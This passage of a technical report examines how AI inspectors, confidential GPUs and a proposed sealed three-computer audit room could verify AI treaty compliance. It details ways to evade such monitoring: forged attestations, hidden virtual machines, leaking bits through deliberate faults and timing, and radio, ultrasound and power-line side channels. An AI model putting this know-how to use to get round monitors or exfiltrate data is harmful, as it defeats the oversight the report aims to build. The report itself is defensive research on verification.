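| Is all the cryptography implemented correctly? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

The first two questions depend on the paper, and the system rejected every wrong paper. With the right papers, it gave five unexpected answers to these questions, and Rowstron read the explanations and judged all five correct. One codebase lacked the changes to the Linux kernel that its paper described, and another lacked the Android app. The answers also depend heavily on what the host supplies. In a third case, the auditor could not find the scripts for an experiment, which the paper had said were in a different branch of the project.

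The other three questions are more subjective, and they concern only the code, which was the same in both rounds. Even so, 18 of the 63 answers (29 percent) changed. Rowstron's figure of less than 20 percent is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. He found that the changed answers were mostly borderline cases. The question about cryptography is the least subjective of the three, but its answers were the least stable. For five codebases, the answer switched between yes and no. An inspecting party could hardly accuse a rival state based on an answer that might be different the next day.

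Rowstron used Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, to check the auditor's conclusions instead of checking every statement by hand. He gave it the papers, the code and the auditor's conclusions, which it compared with its own. The two matched on all 42 answers to the first two questions and differed on 11 of the other 63, although three of those differed only in the reasoning. Some of the errors were serious. The auditor had classified one codebase as complete although its source files were empty shells, and had reported insecure homemade cryptography in another where Gemini CLI found none. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemini CLI used the same underlying model as the auditor and could read the auditor's conclusions.

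### Small mismatches are harder to find

The control was easy because a random wrong paper describes a completely different system. A dishonest host would submit code that matches the agreement almost everywhere. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, tested language models on smaller mismatches like these. They collected 92 real cases in which published code departs from its paper in a way that matters, for instance by squeezing a number into a range the paper never mentions. They gave each of 22 models the paper and the code and asked for a list of mismatches. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7 percent of the 92 cases.

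The models had the most difficulty when the code contained something important that the paper left out. A hidden switch that skips the safety tests would be such a case. The models also did worse as the code got longer. Half of the codebases in the study had fewer than about 39,000 tokens, while the one in the imagined inspection has 100,000.

However, the models seldom raised false alarms. In a closer check of 20 papers, about 95 percent of the mismatches that Gemini 2.5 Pro reported were real, but it found only 41 percent of the known mismatches. If an AI inspector behaved the same way, we could trust a verdict of "not compliant" much more than a verdict of "compliant".

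These results understate what an inspector could do today. Newer models are stronger, and an auditor that asks dozens of specific questions may find more than a model that makes one list. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a team of cooperating agents to improve both the share of mismatches found and the accuracy of the reports by up to 22.8 percent. But the mismatches in *SciCoQA* were mostly oversights and simplifications, and a host that hides something on purpose would be harder to catch.

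### What the prototype did not test

Rowstron's experiments did not test confidentiality or erasure. His computer's AMD processor lacked the necessary security features, so he emulated the enclave and its attestation in software. The auditor also sent what it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a language model on Google's servers. This did no harm because the code was already public, but in a real inspection it would have sent the host's secrets outside the sealed environment from the first question on.

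Rowstron describes the outside model as a significant compromise. The design also allows a small open model, such as Llama-8B, to run entirely inside the enclave, but he expected worse answers from it and did not evaluate it. The outside model is also a problem for the inspecting party, because the attestation covers only the software in the enclave and doesn't verify which model produced the answers or what instructions that model had.

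Other projects have run parts of such an inspection in real enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran safety tests on a language model in Amazon's enclaves. The enclaves had no graphics processors, so the tests were slow and expensive and needed a compressed version of the model.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) come closest to a full demonstration in *Double Blind Evals*. They loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, together with another organization's private test questions. They aimed to keep the questions secret from Google and the model secret from the testers. This makes Rowstron's missing piece look achievable, since a capable proprietary model could now run in the enclave with the host's files.

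The trial relied on trust that rival states would not have. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the attestation. The testers also accepted that part of the model's software was closed to inspection, because rewriting it in open components would have taken too much work. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review were a greater obstacle than computing cost. Enclave hardware also has weaknesses, which matter more when the opponent is a state.

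### The copies that remain

Rowstron calls the auditor's state ephemeral, meaning it disappears when the session ends. Real hardware would give this claim some basis. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip creates a new key whenever an enclave starts, encrypts the enclave's main memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Any data left in memory should then be unreadable. The emulated enclave had no such key, and the experiments did not include a check of what the computer's memory held afterward.

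Even a perfect wipe of the auditor would leave several other copies of the session.

| Copy | Who holds it | When it becomes unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's working memory | The enclave | At shutdown, if the hardware works as designed |
| Evidence locker | The host | When the host deletes it |
| Encrypted log with the full transcript | The inspecting party | When every copy of the log or of the host's key is gone |
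| Google's abuse-monitoring records | Google | After 55 days under the standard policy |
| Logs in the Google account used for the model | The host, if it supplies the account | After at most 55 days by default, unless someone saves them in a dataset |

The last two exist only because of the outside model. Google's *Abuse monitoring* states that the company keeps prompts, context and outputs for 55 days, and that authorized employees may read flagged material. A host with a special contract might get better terms. The account logs are separate, and Google's *Data logging and sharing* states that the owner can turn them off. They are on by default for one common type of request in projects created since October 26, 2026, so somebody who set up the same system today could create them without noticing.

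The evidence locker is the host's store of records from the session, which the host can use to prove that it followed the rules. The locker adds little risk to the host's secrets, since the host already has the files. The inspecting party is more exposed, because the records show what its auditor searched for and which files it opened, and over several inspections they could reveal its checklist.

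The encrypted log is the bigger problem for the host. The protocol limits the auditor's answers to 80 bits a session, but afterward the inspecting party receives an encrypted file of the full transcript, including material that the auditor read. If the auditor has read the whole imagined codebase, the file contains all 400 kilobytes of it. The inspecting party cannot read the file without the host's key, which is now the only protection. For as long as the file exists, the host has to keep the key safe from spies and careless employees, and the encryption has to withstand future advances in code-breaking. The host cannot check that the inspecting party has deleted every copy.

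The arrangement is also awkward for the inspecting party, because if the host tricked the auditor with a planted instruction, the proof is in a log that only the host can open. The host could make the log permanently unreadable by destroying the key, but then nobody could use the log to settle a dispute.

Encrypting the log with a different key would remove some of this dependence on the host. To monitor the customers of AI companies, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes encrypting stored conversations with a key that only the enclave holds. If an inspection did the same, neither side could open the log alone, and both would have to approve the program that reads it. But the enclave would have to keep its key after the verdict, so it could no longer erase everything when it shuts down.

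## Confidential GPUs: what the chip protects, wipes and fails to protect

The first enclaves protected only programs on a server's main processor, the CPU. A capable AI inspector also needs graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices with their own memory, so the protection has to cover the GPUs and their connection to the CPU. Nvidia has offered this since its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100 that Trask and colleagues used.

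Nvidia describes the feature only in outline and keeps much of the software closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out many of the details from patents, open-source drivers and messages they intercepted on a server with H100s (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026).

### Joining a virtual machine to a GPU

On the CPU side, the enclave is a confidential virtual machine, a complete simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a temporary key. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The server's operator can start and stop the virtual machine but should see only encrypted data in its memory. Adding a GPU takes several steps:

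1. **Secure start.** Before the GPU runs any of its built-in software, its security processors check that Nvidia has signed it.
2. **Key exchange.** The driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a master secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
3. **Firewall.** The GPU blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory and from most of its control registers.
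4. **Attestation.** The GPU signs a report with 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with Nvidia, and compares the measurements with the values Nvidia has published.
5. **Transfers.** The virtual machine encrypts its data and places it in a staging buffer, an unprotected area of memory that both devices can reach. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it. Results come back the same way.

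*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) adds that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation passes. A GPU that fails the check should therefore never receive the secret.

Step 4 is awkward in a sealed room because the checking software normally contacts Nvidia's online services to find out whether any certificate has been revoked and what the correct measurements are. An air-gapped machine cannot do that, so the parties would have to run the check before disconnecting it or bring in copies of Nvidia's lists.

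Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Some registers have to stay open so that the operator can manage the GPU. Nvidia has not published what these 1,042 do, and Gu and colleagues call on it to explain.

According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), heavy computation on Hopper GPUs runs at close to normal speed in confidential mode, but jobs that move a lot of data between CPU and GPU slow down. An inspector that keeps its cache on the GPU would mostly avoid this slowdown.

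### Which memory is encrypted

A GPU has to calculate with unencrypted data. On Hopper, the model weights, the code under inspection and the key-value cache are stored in plaintext in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, and only the firewall keeps the operator out. The CPU, by contrast, encrypts everything it writes to the virtual machine's private memory. Chip generations differ mainly in the connections.

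| Generation | GPU's own memory | Connection to the CPU | Connections between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Plaintext behind a firewall | Encrypted data, with some control information in the open | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell | Access-controlled; one single-GPU mode also encrypts traffic to external video memory | Encrypted data | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin | Protected, by Nvidia's description | Encrypted | Encrypted across a rack of 72 GPUs |

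The entry on external video memory comes from Nvidia's release notes, and the description of Rubin's memory from Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus between its processors.

High-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks on it from their analysis because opening the package is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. That assumption is fair for a dishonest cloud employee but weaker for a state, which could buy a few hundred chips to practice on.

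The unencrypted connections on Hopper matter as soon as the inspector needs more than one GPU. Llama 3 70B, the model in the worked example, takes up about 140 gigabytes with its weights stored as 2-byte numbers, and the cache for the imagined codebase adds 33. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the inspection needs at least three. These GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, the kind of internal states from which Nikolaou and colleagues recovered the exact input text. Nvidia's solution for Hopper systems with several GPUs is to assign the whole group to one customer and treat the wiring between them as private, which does not help if the adversary owns the building. Qwen3.6-27B would need only about 61 gigabytes for weights and cache and would fit on a single H100, so with Hopper the parties might have to accept a smaller and less capable inspector.

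Blackwell encrypts these connections, but on a server with several GPUs, the operator runs the software that manages the switches between the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* found that a customer can confirm that each GPU is in confidential mode, but that the attestation does not cover the switch software, its settings or its routing tables.

The staging buffer also leaks some information. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves the headers readable. An operator could watch the commands and perhaps make the GPU skip or repeat some of them. Transfers of 4,096 bytes also took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, so timing a transfer gives some indication of its size. None of this exposes the code itself, but an operator could use it to infer when the inspector is busy and roughly what kind of work it is doing.

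A more serious gap is that nobody outside Nvidia can fully check how the largest transfers work, because closed software called CUDA moves the model weights and the user's data. Gu and colleagues could see which keys CUDA requested, but they had to infer how it used those keys.

### How the GPU wipes freed memory

When a program releases GPU memory, the old contents have to go before anything else uses the space. In confidential mode, the wipe works as follows:

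1. The driver in the virtual machine writes commands to overwrite the memory with zeros. It splits large areas into chunks.
2. It signs the commands. Recent versions of the driver have a separate key for this purpose.
3. A security processor on the GPU checks each signature and overwrites the chunk.
4. The security processor reports each chunk as finished. After the last one, it also clears the chip's caches and reports that the whole block is gone.

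The operator can read these commands in the staging buffer but cannot change them without invalidating the signature. The reports in step 4 have no such protection. The security processor can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt them, and Gu and colleagues found no key to protect what it sends back. The operator could tamper with the reports, and the driver might then treat memory as clean before the wipe has finished.

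Gu and colleagues traced the commands through the driver but did not read the memory afterward. Their study is therefore good evidence that the driver issues a wipe command, but weaker evidence that the wipe is complete.

The wipe also happens only when software releases the memory. Programs that serve language models often reserve one large block for the key-value cache when they start and reuse it across requests, so the cached codebase could stay on the GPU long after the verdict. Requiring a GPU reset after every verdict would be safer. According to Nvidia's patents, a reset deletes all session keys and wipes the memory before the rest of the server can access it.

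Neither method reaches the server's disks, logs or firmware. The operator may also have recorded the encrypted traffic in the staging buffer during the inspection. Once both ends have deleted their keys, that recording should be unreadable unless someone saved a key or the encryption is later broken.

### Does attestation prove erasure?

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the Claude developer Anthropic, describes checks for people whose secret data goes to an AI model on someone else's computer. The data's owner should be able to confirm which program is running, and to audit it to make sure that it doesn't save, copy or log the data in a way that allows later access.

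For this to work, every party needs the program's source code and needs to know that the running program came from it, since whoever builds the program could add hidden code. The best solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source independently and gets exactly the same file. Debugging functions must be off, because they would let the operator see inside the running program.

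In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic class the audit as optional because a customer can choose to trust the company that owns the model, but rival states do not have that choice. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also rely entirely on checks of the program and do not ask for evidence after the session that the data is gone.

Attestation has the same limitation. It shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. For the host to conclude that no copy of its codebase remains, several other things have to be true:

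- The program deletes everything, including temporary files and anything that its libraries have stored. The parties can check much of this in the source code, but not in Nvidia's closed software.
- The program stayed unaltered until it finished. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that the measurement describes the machine at launch, and that a flaw in the operating system could let an attacker change the program later. Settings that the measurement leaves out can also change what the program does.
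- No readable snapshot survives. An operator can copy encrypted memory or a disk at any time, and a later wipe does not touch the copy.
- The signing key is safe. As Gloria Z notes, anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce a valid report for any program without having the chip.

A second attestation after the wipe would not prove that the memory was erased, because it would only identify the program the machine loaded next. The inspector could sign a statement that it has deleted the code, but the statement is only as reliable as the inspector. Even a perfect attestation does not show that the approved program leaves nothing behind. The auditor in Agentic Witnessing, for example, produces an encrypted transcript by design.

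Attestation is still useful for erasure. If the chip and its keys are sound, it gives the host good reason to think that the agreed deletion program was in place when the secrets went in. It cannot test the memory, so confirming the erasure requires a separate check, such as a proof of secure erasure.

### Physical attacks since 2025

Researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves in the autumn of 2025. The most far-reaching is TEE.fail (TEE stands for trusted execution environment). Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price at about $170,000.

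Researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that had every security update and that Intel's own system still rated as trusted. With these keys, they could sign a false attestation for any program. They also obtained secret signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

Nvidia's protection failed as a result. Chuang and colleagues ran AI programs without protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by using a report from a GPU in a different computer. They could do this without breaking the GPU, because a user's trust in it depends on the virtual machine connected to it.

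Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes. It requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Those are serious obstacles for an outsider, but a state that runs the server already has both.

The other two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came out a few weeks earlier and also captured sensitive data from memory. According to SecurityWeek, they worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers, so buying newer machines no longer avoids the problem.

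Intel and AMD published advisories on TEE.fail, but both consider such physical attacks out of scope for their products, and SC Media reports that neither plans a fix. Intel has indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory, so Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They say users must make sure they can trust whoever runs the building. Some services now check that a chip is in a known data center before sending it secrets.

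In 2026, researchers also attacked GPU memory directly. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that gave the attacker full control of a computer through its Nvidia graphics card. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that someone who shares a machine with a victim can steal encryption keys while they are briefly in GPU memory. These attacks were on graphics cards and may not work on data-center GPUs in confidential mode.

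Some attacks don't require physical access. Gu and colleagues cite twelve papers on security flaws in the AMD and Intel technologies that protect virtual machines. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, but an attestation from a machine without the latest update then provides little assurance.

### Whose building the machine is in

An enclave is much easier to break with physical access to the machine, so the machine's location largely determines who bears the risk.

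Suppose the machine running the inspector is in the host's building and the host has extracted an attestation key. The host can load an altered inspector that always returns "compliant" and sign a report identifying it as the approved version. The host may also be able to read the inspecting party's checklist. The host's secrets are fairly safe, because they never leave its territory.

If the machine is in the inspecting party's building, the host has to send its codebase there encrypted, and releases the decryption key only after checking the attestation. With a stolen attestation key, the inspecting party could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave, obtain the decryption key and decrypt the whole codebase. No erasure procedure would help, because the approved inspector, which was supposed to delete the code, would never have run.

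| | Machine in the host's building | Machine in the inspecting party's building |
|---|---|---|
| Who can attack the hardware | Host | Inspecting party |
| What a broken enclave allows | A forged verdict; theft of the checklist | Theft of the codebase |
| Who bears the main loss | Inspecting party | Host |
| Can the loss be repaired? | Partly, by inspecting again with other equipment | No |
| What erasure mainly protects | The checklist | The codebase |

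Sastre argues that with warheads, a leak does more lasting harm than cheating discovered late. The same reasoning suggests putting the hardware in the host's building. The inspecting party then needs a way to trust the verdict without relying on the enclave.

Running the inspection in the host's building has two other drawbacks for the inspecting party. Enclaves do not guarantee that a program will finish, so a host that expects a bad verdict can cut the power. The agreement would need a rule for interrupted inspections, and a host that has too many of them should probably fail. The host can also start a second virtual machine that the first cannot detect. Gloria Z raises this as a way to hide AI work from monitors, but a host could also use it to run the approved inspector in private and edit the code under inspection until it passes.

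A neutral site would keep both parties away from the hardware most of the time, but it would not solve the problem of the manufacturer's keys. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, and Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors based in the same country. In an inspection between the United States and China, China would have to consider that American agencies might obtain a signing key without going near the machine. Commercial services that run AI models in attested hardware, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, do not need a rival government to trust them.

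### When breaking an enclave does not pay

An enclave that can be broken may still be good enough if breaking it costs the attacker more than the secret is worth. The limit that Stephenson and colleagues put on their scheme, in which *k* hardware providers would have to collude to steal a secret, treats each provider's chance of being caught as independent of the others. In an appendix, they assume instead that a larger conspiracy attracts extra attention. If *p* is the chance of catching a provider who acts alone, the chance of catching the colluders is

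*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*γ*),

where a value of *γ* above 1 makes big conspiracies easier to catch. With a penalty *C* for each colluder, theft does not pay if the secret's value *V* satisfies

*V* ≤ *k* × *C* × *P* / (1 − *P*).

Their example has five cloud providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret. They set *p* at 0.5 percent and *γ* at 2. The exponent is then 3² = 9, and the chance of catching all three is 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4 percent. The condition becomes

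*V* ≤ 3 × 0.0441 / 0.9559 × *C* ≈ 0.138 × *C*.

To set the penalty, Stephenson and colleagues assume that a provider caught stealing would lose its whole confidential computing business. They estimate the market at $15 billion a year with a 25 percent profit margin. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those profits are worth $37.5 billion, or $7.5 billion for each of the five providers. The scheme would then protect secrets worth up to about $1 billion. They call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc.

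The figure is too optimistic for an AI inspection. Splitting a secret protects it only while it is in pieces, and a language model has to read the code in one place. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption, one of the main ways to compute on data that stays encrypted, was not yet practical for running AI models. An attacker therefore has to break only one enclave while the inspector is working. With *k* = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the limit falls from about $1 billion to about $38 million, and the training methods of a leading AI developer are probably worth far more than that.

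The assumed chance of detection, *p*, is also hard to defend. A cloud provider that steals from a customer could be exposed by its employees or logs, which would damage its reputation. A state that opens a server in its own guarded building may run almost no risk of being caught, and as *p* approaches zero, so does the value that the enclave can protect. The model leaves out the cost of the attack, but adding the $1,000 for TEE.fail would make no difference. A larger penalty would help only if somebody could impose it. The parties have more control over *p*, which they can raise with seals, cameras and guards from both sides, so that neither side is ever alone with the machine.

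## A sealed room with three computers that check one another

An enclave requires two rivals to trust the same chip. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, considers this close to impossible and advises the field to give such chips a much lower priority. One of his reasons is an attack that changes only a chip's doping, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. The sabotaged chip has the same parts and layout as a sound one, so the difference probably wouldn't show even under an electron microscope.

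In June 2026, Cankaya proposed a design in which each side needs to trust only its own hardware. At least three computers, supplied by the host, the inspecting party and a third party, stand in a sealed room inside the host's data center. They come from different supply chains, run different software and sit behind an air gap, with a few closely monitored optical fibers as the only way in or out. All receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the room unless their outputs match. Nobody has built such a room, and Cankaya describes his paper as a working draft meant to invite criticism.

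### A veto for each side

Suppose the inspecting party has rigged its computer to send out a page of the codebase instead of the verdict. The host's computer reads the same files and produces "compliant". Because the outputs differ, the page stays in the room. Similarly, a host that has bypassed its safety tests cannot get a forged "compliant" verdict out of the room while the inspecting party's computer produces "not compliant". An attacker would have to make every computer produce the same false output, including the one its rival supplied.

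Cankaya requires all three computers to agree, so the third cannot break a tie between the other two. It can still help to explain a mismatch, because a disagreement between only two computers doesn't show which one is wrong.

Aircraft, railways and spacecraft have long used redundant computers whose outputs are compared, though usually to guard against breakdowns. The precedents for guarding against sabotage are research prototypes. SAFER PATH was meant to spread a program over physically different processors, any of which might be rigged, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip. In TrustGuard, which Cankaya considers the most relevant precedent, a small checking device recalculates an untrusted processor's arithmetic before any output leaves. The device's prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that engineers could hope to prove it correct.

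A machine that can run a large model is far too complex for even its owner to produce such a proof. Cankaya therefore divides each party's computer in two. The instructor is a simple device that the party can fully check. It compares bits and controls where data goes. The executor consists of ordinary AI chips and does the heavy calculation. To check a result the host claims, the instructor gives the executor the inputs but not the claimed result, so a rigged executor cannot simply return that result.

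This works well for results made up of thousands of numbers that nobody could guess. It offers little protection for an AI inspector's verdict, because a rigged executor could return "compliant" without reading anything. For the verdict, each side would need AI chips that its rival had no opportunity to rig.

### One audit, from challenge to verdict

The room belongs to a larger scheme for checking how a data center uses its AI chips. Devices called network taps copy the traffic between the AI servers and the outside world, compute hashes of it and send only the hashes to the inspecting party. The host keeps the traffic itself. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the taps in detail but have not yet built one. At any later time, the inspecting party can pick some of the hashes and demand an audit, which would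 go as follows:

1. The inspecting party sends the chosen hashes into the room over a one-way optical link.
2. The host supplies the matching records, a description of what they are, and the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
3. Each computer hashes the records and compares the results with the challenge.
4. Each computer repeats the AI calculation to confirm that it gives the recorded output.
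5. Each computer judges whether the work was allowed. An AI inspector would do this where the question takes judgment, such as whether someone used a model for a banned purpose.
6. The computers compare their verdicts.
7. If the verdicts match, the host's equipment sends out a fresh copy of the signal while both sides watch.

A favorable verdict consists only of the hashes the inspecting party sent in. An unfavorable one may point to the hashes of the suspicious records. The imagined codebase could go through the same procedure without step 4, starting from the hash the host handed over in advance.

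The host fails the audit outright if it cannot produce a record that matches its hash. A calculation that comes out differently leads to an investigation, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. A disagreement between the computers also leads to an investigation.

A small room is enough for a large data center because the audits are random samples. If a fraction *p* of the host's workloads break the rules, the chance that *n* audits catch at least one of them is

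1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 300 audits and a violation rate of 1 percent, the chance is about 95 percent, however large the data center is.

The formula assumes that the inspector recognizes every violation it audits. If it recognized 46.7 percent of them, the best success rate in *SciCoQA*, it would have a 75 percent chance of catching the host in 300 audits, and would need about 640 audits to restore the 95 percent chance. More audits would not help against a kind of violation that the inspector never recognizes.

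### Glass splitters, one-way links and re-emission

Both sides have to trust the parts that carry signals between the computers, so Cankaya keeps these parts simple enough for both to examine.

An optical splitter copies a light signal from one fiber into two or more. The simplest kind consists of glass fibers with their cores fused together. Splitters deliver identical inputs to all the computers and give the host a copy of everything the inspecting party's computer sends out, so the inspecting party's computer cannot send its owner a private message.

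The one-way link stops the room's computers from replying along the line that brings in challenges. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, can sit between them. The host can also attach splitters to the line and watch for any light coming back.

A rigged computer could send the correct verdict and still hide information in the exact wavelength, brightness or timing of the light. To guard against this, the host's equipment re-emits the signal by converting the light into an electrical signal and back into new light, which preserves only the bits. It can also hold verdicts back and release them in batches or at random times. Because a dishonest host could change the bits at this stage, another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspecting party's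 computer, which compares it with what it sent.

The splitters and isolators contain no software or logic that could favor one side. Either party can examine them under a microscope. Cankaya also wants them to be easy to swap, so that inspectors can take one to a laboratory at short notice if the microscope is not enough. Baker and colleagues similarly propose that monitoring devices in general have simple, open designs that are the same for all parties and that all parties have vetted.

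If the inspecting party's computer detects that the host has altered a verdict, it can raise the alarm only through the host's equipment. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel for the network taps as an open question, and the room has the same problem. A digital signature would help, because the host could then block a verdict but not forge one. The signature method would have to allow only one valid signature per verdict, because otherwise the computer could hide information in its choice of signature.

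### What a deliberate fault can leak

Even if every released verdict is clean, the inspecting party can learn something from an audit that produces no verdict. A rigged computer can send a signal by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which makes the comparison fail. Cankaya counts each fault as one bit and wants the parties to agree on a tolerated fault rate, above which they investigate.

Suppose the parties agree to accept a failure rate of 1 percent. If there are no genuine faults, the inspecting party's computer can fail deliberately about 10 times in 1,000 audits without raising suspicion. If each failure leaks one bit, the total is about 10 bits.

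The real limit is higher because the audits that succeed also carry information. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose which 10 of 1,000 audits fail, so the pattern can convey log₂(2.6 × 10²³), or about 78 bits. The timing of each failure can add more. Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much for the opposite danger, a host that smuggles results out of its own servers by faking hardware failures. If a server can break off an answer at any of 8,000 tokens, the stopping point carries log₂(8,000), or about 13 bits. They estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has around 96 genuine failures a day, enough to hide roughly a kilobit a day.

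| What the inspecting party can observe | Most that 10 faults in 1,000 audits can carry |
|---|---|
| Only the total number of faults, from 0 to 10 | 3.5 bits |
| Which audits failed | 78 bits |
| Which audits failed, and at which of 8,000 moments | More than 200 bits |

With the last of these, a rigged computer could reveal enough of a 256-bit encryption key for the inspecting party to find the rest by trial and error. Wiping the computer between audits might not prevent this, because the host has to load its model weights each time the computers repeat one of the model's calculations, and the choice of challenge could signal to a rigged computer which bit of the weights to report next.

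Cankaya tolerates some leakage from the host's production servers, because a trickle of data is of little use for running a secret AI project. He is much stricter about the audit room, where the inspecting party's programmable devices work on model weights, customer data and training data. There, he writes, "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential".

The host can also exploit faults by having its computer disagree whenever an audit is about to uncover a violation, so that no verdict leaves the room. A host that breaks the rules in fewer than 1 percent of its workloads could pass off every such audit as one of the tolerated faults. Repeating the failed audits would expose this, because the same records would keep failing, but each repeat gives the inspecting party's computer another chance to leak a bit. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries would be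 acceptable.

The parties could reduce the problem by making every audit take the same amount of time. They could also have the room repeat failed audits internally and report only the total number of faults in each batch. The inspecting party would then learn at most 3.5 bits from the 10 faults, but it would have to wait for the whole batch.

### Radio, sound and power lines

A rigged computer might also send data without using the fibers. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), another study by Cankaya, collects published demonstrations. Researchers have used ordinary memory chips as radio transmitters and sent 100 kilobits per second through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. Others have used ultrasound to send 17 megabits per second through 6 centimeters of steel. Software alone can send about a kilobit per second down a power cable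 by varying the processor's workload, and hidden hardware could send megabits per second. Cooling water can carry sound and electrical signals.

The study looks for affordable ways to limit such leaks from production servers to a few kilobits per second. Model weights would be fairly safe at that rate, but at 5 kilobits per second the imagined codebase could leak in less than 11 minutes and an encryption key in a twentieth of a second.

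The highest rate at which a channel can carry information is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Defenders can weaken the signal with shielding or drown it out with a jammer. To limit a radio band one gigahertz wide to a kilobit per second, they have to push the signal about 62 decibels below the noise, which makes it 1.4 million times weaker. For the audit room, a limit of one bit per hour might be more suitable. By the same formula, that takes about 127 decibels, or a signal another 3.6 million times weaker.

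Some enclosures designed to an American government specification already weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, and jamming could add to this. However, an enclosure for AI servers needs openings for electricity, air and coolant. Power cables are especially hard to secure because even high-grade commercial filters usually let kilohertz frequencies through. If 10 kilohertz of bandwidth stays open and the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise, one cable can carry up to 67,000 bits per second. MIRI estimates that a jammer paired with a sensor that subtracts the known noise could reduce this to tens of bits per second. That would be good enough for a production server, but an encryption key could still leak from the audit room in less than half a minute.

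Other defenses in the study are mechanical. Vibration mounts and empty space between racks block sound. The cooling water can fall through open air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts the path for sound and leaves no place for a hidden cable. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if somebody drilled up from a tunnel.

Governments already have rules for rooms that must leak almost nothing. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) covers rooms for handling the most sensitive intelligence, and TEMPEST is the code name for partly classified standards against stray emissions. Cankaya considers such rooms unsuitable for mass deployment, partly because workers assemble and test the filters mostly by hand. But an audit room may need only three server racks, so the cost and slow production matter much less. Secure government rooms are still an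 imperfect precedent because their owners choose the equipment inside, whereas at least one computer in the audit room comes from a rival and might transmit on purpose.

The shielding also has to stay intact, so Cankaya relies heavily on physical guarding. Cameras, sensors and possibly guards would record who enters the building and which devices they touch. The sensors would send the inspecting party only an alarm. To make bribery harder, the host could insist on teams of inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another. Baker and colleagues accept that bribery could still defeat such precautions, but point out that a host runs that risk whenever it keeps secrets in a data center.

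Cankaya assumes that both sides will cheat only if they expect to get away with it. This favors the defenders, because an attacker has to get past every layer of protection each time, and a single failure can expose it. But a state could build a copy of the room and practice there in secret.

### Identical answers from different chips

Computers from different makers often give slightly different results for the same AI calculation. They round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may not equal *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add numbers in different orders. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found differences of about two ten-millionths between the two main families of processors, x86 and ARM, in models that convert text into lists of numbers. A language model chooses its words one at a time, and if two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change the choice. The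 rest of the text may then change too, so two computers could reach opposite verdicts even if neither has been tampered with.

Accepting results that are only approximately equal would leave room for cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) examined such checks and found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the errors were too large for meaningful guarantees. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Even then, approximate equality would not be enough for the comparison in step 6, which needs identical verdicts.

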